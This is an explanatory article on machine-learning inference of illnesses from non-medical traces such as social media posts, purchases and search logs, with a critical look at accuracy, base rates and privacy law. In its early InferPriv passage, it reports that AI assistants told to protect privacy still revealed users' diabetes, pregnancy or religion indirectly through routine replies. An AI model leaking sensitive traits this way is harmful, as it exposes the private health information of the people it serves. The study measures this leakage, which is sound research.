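# Inferring Health Conditions from Non-Medical Data with Machine Learning

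## What it means to infer health from non-medical data

Machine-learning models can estimate whether a person has an illness, or will develop one, from data that no doctor, hospital or insurer produced. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) compared the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients with their medical records. The quarter of patients who most used a group of words including "god", "family" and "pray", which are not medical terms, were 15 times as likely to have a diabetes diagnosis as the quarter who used it least. This estimate is imprecise because only 49 of the patients had diabetes, and its confidence interval starts at about 3 and has no upper limit.

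To infer health from non-medical data is to draw a conclusion about a person's health from data generated outside a medical setting, such as conversations, shopping or web browsing. *Data, privacy, and the greater good* (Horvitz and Mulligan, *Science*, July 2015) calls these conclusions "category-jumping" inferences when a model makes them. US law protects the original data lightly, but it strongly protects the same conclusion about a disease when it comes from a clinic.

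Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, and Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, write that US privacy laws generally assume "the semantics of data are relatively fixed and knowable". Under this assumption, legislators can decide in advance that a blood test is health information and a status update is not. But a model can be used to infer health information from a status update even if the writer didn't intend to share any. Their main example is postpartum depression, which doctors otherwise detect largely from what mothers report about themselves. Researchers, including Horvitz, had found that shifts in new mothers' activity and language on Facebook predicted the condition. A mother who has decided to tell nobody may therefore reveal it through posts about other things. Inferring the risk from public Twitter posts broke no US privacy law at the time, and Horvitz and Mulligan concluded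 that rules are needed for how data is used as well as how it is collected.

In 2015 such an inference required a purpose-built model. Now a general-purpose large language model, trained on very large amounts of text to read and draw conclusions from new text, can make some of these inferences unaided. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI assistants invented user profiles containing records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages for the user, such as one about a hotel booking. A second language model saw only the message and the reply, and guessed the attribute. For example, a reply that asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast suggests diabetes without mentioning it. Under instructions to protect privacy, three of the five assistants named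 the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, yet the second model had it among its top three guesses in 16% to 25%. Those rates exclude lucky guesses, which the study measured using profiles that held no sensitive records. They still somewhat overstate the second model's success, because a case counted if any one of five replies revealed the attribute.

### Distance from medicine

A trace is a record that ordinary activity leaves behind, such as a query, a post, a purchase, a location or a cursor movement. Traces range from nearly medical to not medical at all. *Sensitive-by-distance* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017) describes a "computational distance" between ordinary data and health data. This distance shrinks as analytical methods improve, as more side data become available, and as the company holding the data spends more on analysis.

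Symptom searches are the non-medical data closest to medical data. Around 80% of US internet users look for health information online, often before they see a professional, according to *Automatic Identification of Web-Based Risk Markers for Health Events*, so search logs contain health information recorded outside the clinic. Some purchases are nearly as close. *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* (Brewer, Hirst and colleagues, 2023) compared the loyalty-card histories of British women with and without ovarian cancer, and found that those with cancer were buying more pain and indigestion remedies about eight months before diagnosis.

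Posts on social networks come next, since they only occasionally mention a headache or a hospital visit. Cursor movements, typing rhythm and phone motion-sensor readings are the furthest from medical data and have no health content. Even so, the review *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) lists location, movement, touchscreen and typing patterns among the possible markers of mental disorders.

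Schneble, Elger and Shaw (2020) make similar distinctions in *All Our Data Will Be Health Data One Day*. They classify medical records as direct health data and exercise data as indirect. Shopping or location data become inferred health data once someone combines them with other sources. The fourth category is "invisible" health data, whose relevance to health only a machine may be able to detect, perhaps years after collection.

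The distance between the data and the health condition matters mostly because it affects whether people can avoid revealing their health. Someone who types a symptom into a search box knows that the query concerns health and can decide against it, but people cannot make the same decision about how they move a mouse. More distant data need not make inferences less accurate, since a healthy person may search for a parent's symptoms, while mouse movements are usually the user's own.

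If data this far removed from medicine can reveal illness, listing protected categories of data may seem pointless. Solove (2024) calls that approach a dead end in *Data Is What Data Does*. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reply that this despair rests on an exaggerated belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". Much of their evidence concerns how researchers build the models.

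### Building a classifier

A classifier is a model that scores each person and uses the score to sort people into groups, such as "likely ill" and "likely not ill". The Facebook study is a convenient example of the steps because it linked posts to medical records.

Merchant and colleagues invited adults who came for care at an urban health system to share their past social media posts and medical records, and kept the 999 who had written at least 500 words. Those participants had written 949,530 status updates, totaling about 20 million words.

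A model needs numbers, so the next step was to turn each person's writing into 700 of them, known as features. Two hundred of the features are topics, clusters of words that tend to occur together, which a statistical procedure found without anyone choosing the words. A person's score on a topic is

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

where the sum runs over the words in the topic, p(word | person) is how often the person uses a word, and p(topic | word) is how strongly that word belongs to the topic. The other 500 features are single words and word pairs, which the researchers picked from the 20,000 most frequent for their association with the diagnoses.

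The ground truth is the evidence of who really has the condition, which here was the diagnosis codes in the medical records. Codes are good but imperfect evidence, since a patient with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy. Many projects have no access to records and use questionnaires instead. Engelmann and Nissenbaum discuss a well-known study that paid online workers to fill in a depression scale and then matched the results to the colours of their social media photographs. A clinician would treat the scale as one piece of evidence beside an interview, a medical history and an examination. A model trained on the scale alone predicts answers to the scale, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum call it "conceptual overfitting" to present this as detection of the illness. The criticism is serious for mental health, where self-report is often all that researchers have. It has less force against a study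 whose ground truth is a biopsy or a doctor's diagnosis. It also would not matter to a buyer, such as an advertiser, who only wants a correlation that helps sell products.

Training fits a rule that turns the features into a probability of the diagnosis. Merchant and colleagues combined the results of 1,000 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features, with some randomness in how it splits. With 700 features and fewer than a thousand people, some features will correlate with diabetes by chance, and a flexible rule will overfit, learning these chance correlations along with the real pattern.

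For that reason, the model has to be tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. The researchers divided the patients into ten equal parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. They chose the 500 words anew in each round, so the test patients did not influence the choice. This procedure guards against chance patterns within the sample, but not against peculiarities of the sample as a whole. Of these patients, 76% were women and 71% were Black, and all came from one health system. Merchant and colleagues caution that the link between religious language and diabetes may be specific to this group.

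Last, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a person. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of a person scored at 80%, whom the system would classify as having the condition if the threshold were 79% but not if it were 81%. A lower threshold flags more people who have the condition, but also more who don't. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and for whom, which can't be determined from training data.

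### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both change with the threshold, so researchers often summarise a model by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

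In the Facebook study, the model predicted diabetes with an AUC of 0.74, which means that, given one patient with diabetes and one without, it ranks them correctly about three times in four. Body-mass index, which doctors use, had an AUC of only 0.64 in the same patients. In the loyalty-card study, purchases of indigestion remedies had an AUC of 0.65 at best. These figures are well above chance but far too low for a doctor to accept as a diagnosis.

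None of these measures answers the question that matters to a person on a list of the "likely ill", which is how many people on the list are ill. That share is the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the group under screening. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of the false-positive rate it reads:

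positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a company screens 100,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which would be excellent for a model that uses non-medical data.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
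| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people on the list, 900 are ill, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The value is low because healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more flags than a high success rate among the ill. The overall percentage of correct answers does not show this problem. The classifier is correct for about 95% of the 100,000 people, while a rule that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99%.

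The same classifier can look far better in a study, because researchers decide how many ill people to recruit. Grunau and Linn call the resulting base rate artificial. A follow-up to the loyalty-card work, *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, plans to compare 1,450 people who have one of ten cancers with 1,450 who do not. The design is sensible for testing whether purchases differ, but half the participants will have cancer. In a sample like that, about 95% of the people the invented classifier flagged would be ill, compared with 15% in the population above.

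The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. When 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, 2% of positive results are correct; when 1,000 in 10,000 have it, 81.6% are. In the same study, 30 physicians attempted problems of this kind, and 26 got the one about diabetes wrong. A common error is to mistake the sensitivity for the positive predictive value, which in the invented example would mean believing that 90% of positive results are correct when only 15% are. A marketing department or an employer is unlikely to interpret such results better than the physicians did.

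Errors compound further when one inference feeds another. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe models that infer how someone is moving from a phone's motion sensor, then infer an emotion from the movement. If each step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time. Language models still make wrong inferences. The system in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) drew some incorrect conclusions from phone data, although its conclusions were often more accurate than the advertising industry's.

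A wrong inference can harm a person just as a correct one can. In a clinic, a second test would clear most of the 4,950 healthy people on the list. An advertiser or employer has little reason to order a second test, and those people may never learn that the list exists. Horvitz and Mulligan give the example of an employer who bases a hiring decision on a model's inference that an applicant has a disability. US disability law forbids this even if the inference is wrong, but an applicant who does not know about the inference will find it hard to complain.

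## Depression predicted from Facebook posts

Postpartum depression is the main example in Horvitz and Mulligan's article. Between 12 and 20% of new mothers in the United States develop it, and by some estimates half of the cases go undetected. Some mothers say nothing because of the stigma, and others assume their low mood is a normal part of having a baby. In *Characterizing and Predicting Postpartum Depression from Shared Facebook Data*, De Choudhury, Counts and colleagues (2014) tried to use mothers' Facebook activity to identify those at risk, if possible before the birth.

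Three of the four authors had attempted something similar on Twitter. For *Predicting Postpartum Changes in Emotion and Behavior via Social Media* (2013), they found 376 new mothers through public birth announcements. They used each mother's posts from the three months before the birth to predict whether her posting would change sharply afterwards. The predictions were right 71% of the time, and 80 to 83% of the time when they also used posts from the first two or three weeks after the birth. But the researchers did not know which of the women had depression, and a mother may tweet less just because she is busy with a baby. For the Facebook study, they asked the mothers directly.

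### The study of 165 mothers

The researchers ran an online survey in the summer of 2012 for women who had given birth in the previous nine months. They advertised it on mailing lists for new mothers, on neighbourhood blogs, through Facebook ads and on the parenting site BabyCenter. Some of the BabyCenter ads ran in a forum about postpartum depression, to recruit enough mothers who had experienced it. The researchers offered a draw for four $500 gift cards. Of the 267 women who completed the survey, 174 also let the researchers download their Facebook timelines. Most were White, and their median family income was $80,000.

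The ground truth combined each mother's report of whether a clinician had diagnosed her with postpartum depression since the birth and her score on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about symptoms over the past two weeks. PHQ-9 scores run from 0 to 27, and the researchers counted 15 or more as depression. Of the 28 mothers who reported a diagnosis, 15 still had a high score and 13 no longer did, but all 28 counted as cases. Another 137 mothers had neither a diagnosis nor a high score.

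The remaining nine had a high score but no diagnosis. The researchers could not tell whether these mothers were depressed, so they excluded them, leaving a sample of 165. The decision is understandable, but an early-warning tool would most need to find mothers with undiagnosed depression.

The 165 mothers had posted about 578,000 items over a period of up to 50 weeks before the birth and ten weeks after it. From these the researchers computed 49 measures in four groups:

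- Activity: how much a mother posted, and how regularly.
- Social contact: the likes and comments she received, the posts friends left on her page, and similar counts.
- Content: positive and negative emotion words, and posts that asked a question.
- Linguistic style: mostly grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations.

They then fitted a series of regression models, starting with demographics (age, ethnicity, occupation, income, and whether the baby was a first child or premature) and adding one group of measures at a time. They compared the models using pseudo-R², which is higher when a model fits the outcomes more closely.

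| Information in the model | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.14 |
| Plus activity before the birth | 0.18 |
| Plus social contact before the birth | 0.24 |
| Plus content before the birth | 0.28 |
| Plus linguistic style before the birth | 0.36 |
| Plus Facebook data from the first 30 days after the birth | 0.48 |

The paper describes these values as percentages of variance explained, although it warns that pseudo-R² does not have that meaning. More seriously, every figure in the table measures fit to the mothers whose data were used to build the model. The researchers did not hold back any mothers for a test, so the study does not show how well the model would predict depression in someone new. Fit nearly always improves as a model gets more variables, and this one had 49 Facebook measures for at most 28 cases.

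Deviance, a measure of misfit, fell by 53.9, from 115.2 with demographics alone to 61.3 with all the measures from before the birth. The paper reports this improvement as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with a rough check using the standard test for comparing such models. Under that test, adding 49 measures with no connection to depression would lower the deviance by about 49 on average, and by 53.9 or more roughly 29% of the time. The paper acknowledges that its approach was descriptive and that the false-positive rate is unknown.

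Over the whole period, mothers with postpartum depression on average tagged friends in posts 30% less often than the other mothers, used "I" and "me" about 42% more, and asked 78% more questions. They also received fewer likes and comments. The two groups barely differed in their use of emotion words.

Interviews with six of the mothers suggest why. Five said they had kept their feelings off Facebook, and one told the interviewers, "I actually made sure no one knew about my feelings or thoughts." Another had stopped posting the baby pictures her friends would have expected. Even if a mother doesn't mention her mood in her posts, how often she posts and how people respond can still change.

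### Posts compared with medical records

In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues improved on the ground truth and testing of earlier work. They took diagnoses from hospital records and tested each version of their model on patients whose data had not been used to fit it.

Over 26 months, the team approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a city hospital. About a quarter agreed to share their records and social media data, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook. Of these, 114 had a depression code in their records and had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared. For each of them, the researchers picked five patients without such a code and used only what those patients had written before the same date. After one exclusion, the sample was 683 patients. This five-to-one ratio kept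 the share of depressed patients at a realistic 17%, whereas earlier Twitter studies had used groups of more similar size.

The model predicted depression with an AUC of 0.69 using the words, word pairs and topics in Facebook posts. Using only age, sex and race gave an AUC of 0.57, and adding them to the language data did not improve the predictions.

A score from a model with an AUC of 0.69 is weak evidence about whether any one person has depression. Suppose the scores of patients with and without depression follow bell curves of the same width, and the hospital sets the threshold to catch half of the patients with depression. The model then also flags about 24% of the others. In a group of 600 patients, 100 of them with depression, it flags 50 people correctly and 121 wrongly, and misses the other 50 patients with depression. A flag therefore raises a patient's chance of having depression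 from 17% to 29%. In a population where 7% have depression, the low end of the range Eichstaedt and colleagues cite for the United States, a flagged person's chance would be about 13%.

Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that screening questionnaires agree with medical records about as well as their model does, but the questionnaire figures come from a study of 1,551 elderly adults. Depression that a questionnaire detects but no doctor has recorded also counts as an error in this comparison, so questionnaires may be more accurate than they appear. The records are also imperfect as ground truth because a diagnosis code may reflect only what a patient said about the past. The researchers removed 36 people who took antidepressants without a depression code and 40 with related diagnoses from the comparison group. This makes the groups more distinct, but a hospital that screened everyone would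 have to assess such patients too.

To test how early posts could predict depression, the researchers studied 307 patients, 56 of them with depression, who had written at least 20 words in each of several six-month periods. Predictions from posts in the six months before diagnosis had an AUC of 0.72. Predictions from posts written between nine and three months before diagnosis had an AUC of 0.62, only slightly better than guessing. Doctors often record depression late, so even these earlier posts may not have been written before the illness began.

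The topic most strongly linked to a later diagnosis was medical, with the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". The link was almost as strong for "I", "my" and "me". Other markers fit the usual picture of depression more directly, such as "tears" and "cry" for sadness, "miss" for loneliness, and "hate" and "ugh" for hostility. People with depression visit emergency departments more often than others, which may account for some of the medical words. A model that relies on those words is partly using information close to medical data, even though it comes from Facebook.

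Eichstaedt and colleagues also raise a legal difficulty. They write that applying an algorithm "may change social media posts into protected health information", the US term for patient data that medical institutions must keep confidential. They treated their own linked dataset as protected health information and did not release it. The analysis does not change a post's wording, so a patient who wrote it years earlier had no reason to expect it to be classified this way.

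Merchant and colleagues extended the method to 21 categories of diagnosis in their 999 patients. The language of the patients' posts predicted all 21 better than chance. Adding language to age, sex and race improved the predictions for 18 categories, and language alone predicted 10 better than those demographics did. The AUC was 0.79 for pregnancy (among women), 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. Some markers were unsurprising, such as "drink", "drunk" and "bottle" for alcohol abuse. Hostile language was a marker of both drug abuse and psychoses.

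The two articles share several authors and report the same total of 949,530 status updates from patients of one health system, so Merchant and colleagues' findings do not independently confirm the depression result. They used each patient's whole timeline, including anything the patient wrote after the diagnosis. Their results therefore show that posts and illnesses are associated, but not that posts can predict an illness before it is diagnosed.

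In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) collected 3.4 million private messages and 142,390 images from the Facebook accounts of 223 people. Clinicians had confirmed that 79 had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder and 74 had a mood disorder, in most cases major depression. The other 70 were healthy volunteers. The models used material from the 18 months before each patient's first psychiatric hospitalisation. They distinguished patients with mood disorders from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.77, patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.76, and the two patient groups from each other with an AUC of 0.72. Patients with mood disorders posted photos with more blue and less yellow than the healthy volunteers did.

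These figures are better than those from status updates, and the diagnoses are more reliable. But the task was easier in one way, because it compared people ill enough to need hospital care with volunteers already screened for psychiatric problems. When the model had to choose among all three groups, it classified only 52 to 57% of people correctly. Accuracy was about the same a year before hospitalisation as in the last three months, so the models may be detecting lasting differences between people more than signs of an approaching crisis.

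### Differences between Black and White users

A language marker that predicts depression on average may not predict it equally well in every group. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, with the two groups matched on age and gender. All of them filled in the PHQ-9. The researchers trained one model on the White users' posts and another on a similar amount of text from the Black users, then tested both models on users of each race whose posts had not been used in training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

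| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%. Training on Black users made no difference, which suggests that the problem isn't only that most training data come from White people. White users with more severe depression wrote "I" and "me" more often, which is the best-known marker of depression. Black users wrote these words more than White users overall, but no more when they were depressed.

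Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it shows in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects to the first explanation. He argues that Facebook posts are public and that people who face prejudice have extra reason to show signs of mental illness only in private. If he is right, the finding may not hold for conversation or private messages. Other research supports the general idea that context affects whether depression shows in language. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* found that young adults' symptoms showed in their stories about bad experiences but not in those about good ones.

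The finding is also hard to reconcile with the hospital study, in which 70% of patients were Black and "I" was among the strongest markers. Differences between the studies could explain this. The hospital study used diagnoses while the other used a questionnaire, and emergency patients are not much like people who answer online surveys. Eichstaedt and colleagues controlled for race when they looked for markers, but they reported a single accuracy for the whole sample, so accuracy may have differed between racial groups. Until someone tests both races against the same clinical diagnoses, an average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model would work for a Black user. De Choudhury told Science News, in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, that there would be "profound public health implications" if programs that track depression missed it in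 a large part of the population.

The markers are not specific to depression either. *Head versus heart* (Liu, Ungar and colleagues, 2022) compared the posts of 2,986 Facebook users with their answers to questionnaires on depression and loneliness. Of the 31 word categories associated with loneliness, 27 were also associated with depression, including sadness, anger, health and "I". A classifier built on such words will probably flag many people who are lonely but not depressed.

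### Weak labels and changes of platform

Medical records and clinical interviews are expensive to obtain, so most studies do without them. Many researchers instead search public posts for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia" and count the people who wrote them as patients. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) took models trained on such substitutes for clinical data and tested them on real patients. They studied schizophrenia, but studies of depression use the same shortcuts.

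The researchers built three models from Twitter data. The first treated 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation as patients, the second used 412 people who had announced a diagnosis, and the third used 153 people whose announcements psychiatrists had read and judged genuine. A fourth model used the social media archives of people with clinically confirmed schizophrenia and of healthy volunteers. They first tested each model on its own kind of data, then tested all four on 20 patients and nine healthy people whose data they had set aside.

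| Training data | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on clinically assessed people |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Announced diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Announcements that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Confirmed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best on its own data did worst on real patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is well below chance, meaning it usually gave healthy people higher scores than patients. The words it relied on, which included "mental health", "stigma" and "help", make the reason fairly clear. The model had learned to recognise people who talk about mental illness, because carers, clinicians and campaigners also follow a support organisation. It flagged a healthy participant who had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. The model trained on vetted announcements missed a patient who posted mostly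 about travel and hobbies.

The exact values are uncertain because the final test included only 29 people. The change of platform may also have contributed to the collapse, since the three failed models learned from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from the clinically assessed people came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared the language of the two sites and judged it similar enough to combine, but their test cannot fully separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of a new platform.

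Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* that moving to another platform was enough to substantially reduce the accuracy of classifiers trained to detect depression. They also identified confounding factors in the data that can make a classifier look better than it is. Time causes a related problem. *Then and Now* (2022) questions the common practice of applying one announced diagnosis to everything a person posts over a long and variable period. Depression comes and goes, so many of those posts may date from months when the person was well.

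The field has no agreed way to catch these errors. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* reviewed 75 studies and found no standard process for judging whether their predictions are valid. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), researchers who built some of the early depression models still list those models' clinical and real-world validity among the questions their work raised.

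### Large language models

Large language models remove the need for a purpose-built classifier. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) found that models given no training examples for the task were good at sorting users in several public datasets into depressed and not depressed, but had difficulty judging how severe the depression was. Such models can be small enough to run on affordable local hardware. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated nine of these on a public dataset of posts with emotion labels. It presents its system as a way to decide whom to assess first, not as a substitute for the assessment.

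Models that perform well on these datasets may do less well on patients, for the reasons Ernala and colleagues found. *DepressLLM* (2025) identifies the lack of clinically validated data as the main limit on this research, and notes that many studies use labels that people inferred from the posts. A model can match such labels because it relies on the same cues in the text as the labellers did. It is therefore still unclear how accurately current models would detect clinically diagnosed depression from ordinary posts.

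*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (Xian, Ni and Wang, 2025) provides a firmer test, using data from clinical interviews. The best of the four models tested, DeepSeek-V3, detected depression well without being given any examples, but its severity ratings agreed poorly with those of a human rater, especially for mild cases. Unlike people posting on Facebook, the interviewed patients were answering questions about their symptoms.

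That difference may matter more than the choice of model. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their depression or worry in their own words. They scored the answers with a language model, fixing the scoring method before testing it on 145 new participants. The scores correlated with standard questionnaires at 0.60 to 0.79, compared with 0.39 in an earlier study of ordinary Facebook posts. Newer technology explains part of the gap, since language models had already proved much more accurate than older methods on written answers of this kind. But Rai and colleagues found no such gain for Facebook posts. When they replaced word counts with BERT, an early language model, the correlation for White users fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and for Black users it stayed at about 0.1 or below.

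## Cancer predicted from search queries

Unlike most Facebook posts, search queries often mention symptoms, so they could help detect cancers whose early signs are vague. Pancreatic cancer is the fourth leading cause of cancer death in the United States, and about three-quarters of patients die within a year of diagnosis. Its early signs include indigestion, back pain and itchy skin, which usually have harmless causes, so many patients see a doctor only when the disease is advanced. *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs* (Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, 2016) tested whether a model could detect the disease months earlier from people's searches.

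### Pancreatic cancer in Bing's logs

White and Horvitz worked at Microsoft, so the team could use logs from its search engine, Bing. The logs covered English-speaking users in the United States from October 2013 to May 2015. Each query carried an anonymous browser code, so a family sharing one computer looked like one searcher, and a person with two computers looked like two.

The team had no medical records, so they took their ground truth from the queries themselves. They looked for first-person statements such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" and "why did i get cancer in pancreas". They treated the first such query as the approximate date of diagnosis, then went back through the person's earlier searches. They began with 9.2 million people who had searched for pancreatic cancer or one of its symptoms, and narrowed them down as follows:

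- They removed people with more than 20% health-related queries, who were probably health professionals. This left 7.4 million.
- They removed people with fewer than five search sessions on five different days, which left 6.4 million.
- They found 3,203 people who had typed a first-person diagnosis. The 1,072 who had searched for at least one symptom beforehand became the positive cases.
- As negative cases they took 3,025,046 people who had searched for symptoms over a similar length of time but never for pancreatic cancer.

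The team left out of both groups most of the roughly 480,000 people who had searched for pancreatic cancer, because it could not tell whether they had the disease. Many were presumably worried about themselves or a relative, and a real screening system would have to score them too. Paparrizos and colleagues report similar results in a separate test that included such people, but accuracy fell when they also trained the model to treat these people as healthy.

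Later searches support the guessed diagnoses. In the weeks after the first-person query, over 40% of the positive cases searched for treatments and over 20% for related drugs. Among the negative cases, 0.5% ever searched for treatments and 0.02% for the drugs.

The model combined many decision trees. Its features included the symptoms each person had searched for, the order and pace of those searches, risk factors such as smoking, and the person's location. They also included age and gender, which Bing's software had inferred. The most informative feature was the number of different symptoms a person had searched for. Order also mattered. A search for indigestion lowered the model's estimate of the likelihood of cancer, but a search for indigestion followed by one for abdominal pain raised it.

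The model had an AUC of 0.90 when it used searches up to one week before the first-person query. The logs of 337 positive cases went back far enough to test earlier predictions. For these people, the AUC was 0.91 one week before the query and 0.83 21 weeks before it.

A high AUC is weak evidence that the model would be useful for such a rare disease. The table shows how many people the model would flag at different thresholds.

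| False-positive rate | Share of cases found | Cases found (of 1,072) | False alarms (of 3,025,046) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 772 | 302,505 |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 391 | 30,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 185 | 3,025 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 89 | 303 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 52 | 30 |

The researchers focused on the two strictest thresholds. They write in the abstract that the model finds 5 to 15% of cases at these thresholds, but in the whole sample it found 4.9% and 8.3%. Figures near 15% occur only in subgroups, such as people who had searched for back pain.

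### Gigerenzer's objection

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, most warnings can be wrong because pancreatic cancer is rare. Gigerenzer (2017) illustrates this in *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* with 100,000 hypothetical users, 10 of whom have undetected pancreatic cancer. A model that finds 10% of cases, the middle of the published range, would flag one of the ten and miss nine. It would also flag about 10 healthy people, so about 10 of the 11 people warned would not have the disease.

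In the study itself, however, correct flags outnumbered false ones by 52 to 30. Gigerenzer's result differs because he used a looser threshold and a lower base rate. The study's counts come from the strictest threshold, which produces a tenth as many false alarms as his, and its sample had about 35 positive cases per 100,000 people, compared with his 10. To separate the two effects, the next table gives the positive predictive value for each combination of threshold and base rate, using the shares of cases found in the whole sample.

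| False-positive rate | 10 cases per 100,000 | 35 cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 23% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 63% |

Gigerenzer's own figure is 9% because he assumed that the model would find 10% of cases instead of 8.3%.

Neither base rate is certain to apply in practice. People who search for symptoms probably have the disease more often than search users in general, which favours the study's figure. But that figure also depends on how the researchers selected the negative cases and on how many patients reveal their diagnosis in their searches. Even with Gigerenzer's base rate, one warning in three would be correct at the strictest threshold. That might be acceptable for a disease this deadly, but the model would miss 95% of cases.

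The reliability of a warning would vary with what else the person had searched for. Among people who had searched for alcoholism or obesity, correct flags outnumbered false ones by an estimated ratio of about 20 to 30 to 1. Among those who had searched for nausea or vomiting, false flags outnumbered correct ones. The alcoholism estimate rests on only 48 positive cases, and the obesity estimate on only 29.

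Gigerenzer also disputed the benefit of a correct warning. Paparrizos and colleagues had written that their method could increase five-year survival, which doctors count from the date of diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis can raise this figure without prolonging anyone's life, an effect called lead-time bias. For example, a patient who will die at 70 whatever the treatment counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find the cancer at 64, but not if they find it at 67. Gigerenzer cited research on the 20 most common solid tumours, in which improvements in survival over 50 years had almost no correlation with falls in death rates.

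A warning five months early could create only a little of this bias, since it would reclassify only patients who would otherwise be counted as dying just short of the five-year mark. But the study has no data on deaths, so it cannot show that earlier warnings would save lives.

### Lung cancer and the trouble with guessed diagnoses

The same method gave better results for lung cancer. *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs* (White and Horvitz, 2016) compared 5,443 Bing users who had announced a lung cancer diagnosis in a query with 4,808,542 who had searched only for symptoms. The model had an AUC of 0.95 and found 3% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and 57% at 1 in 1,000.

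Choosing between those thresholds is hard. At the strict threshold, the model would correctly flag about 180 people with cancer and wrongly flag about 48 without it. At the loose threshold, it would correctly flag about 3,100 but wrongly flag about 4,800.

For 1,629 of the positive cases, the researchers could follow searches back a full year.

| False-positive rate | Cases found one week before the announcement | Cases found one year before |
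|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57.4% | 39.3% |

The first row is the least reliable. Its comparison had only 57,583 negative cases, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 amounts to less than one person.

Searches about coughing and bronchitis were informative, but the model also used details that searchers had not typed in. These included signs that a searcher was male or lived in poverty, which White and Horvitz interpret as stand-ins for smoking. A person could also receive a higher score for living in an area with more older homes, possibly because such homes may lack protection against radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer.

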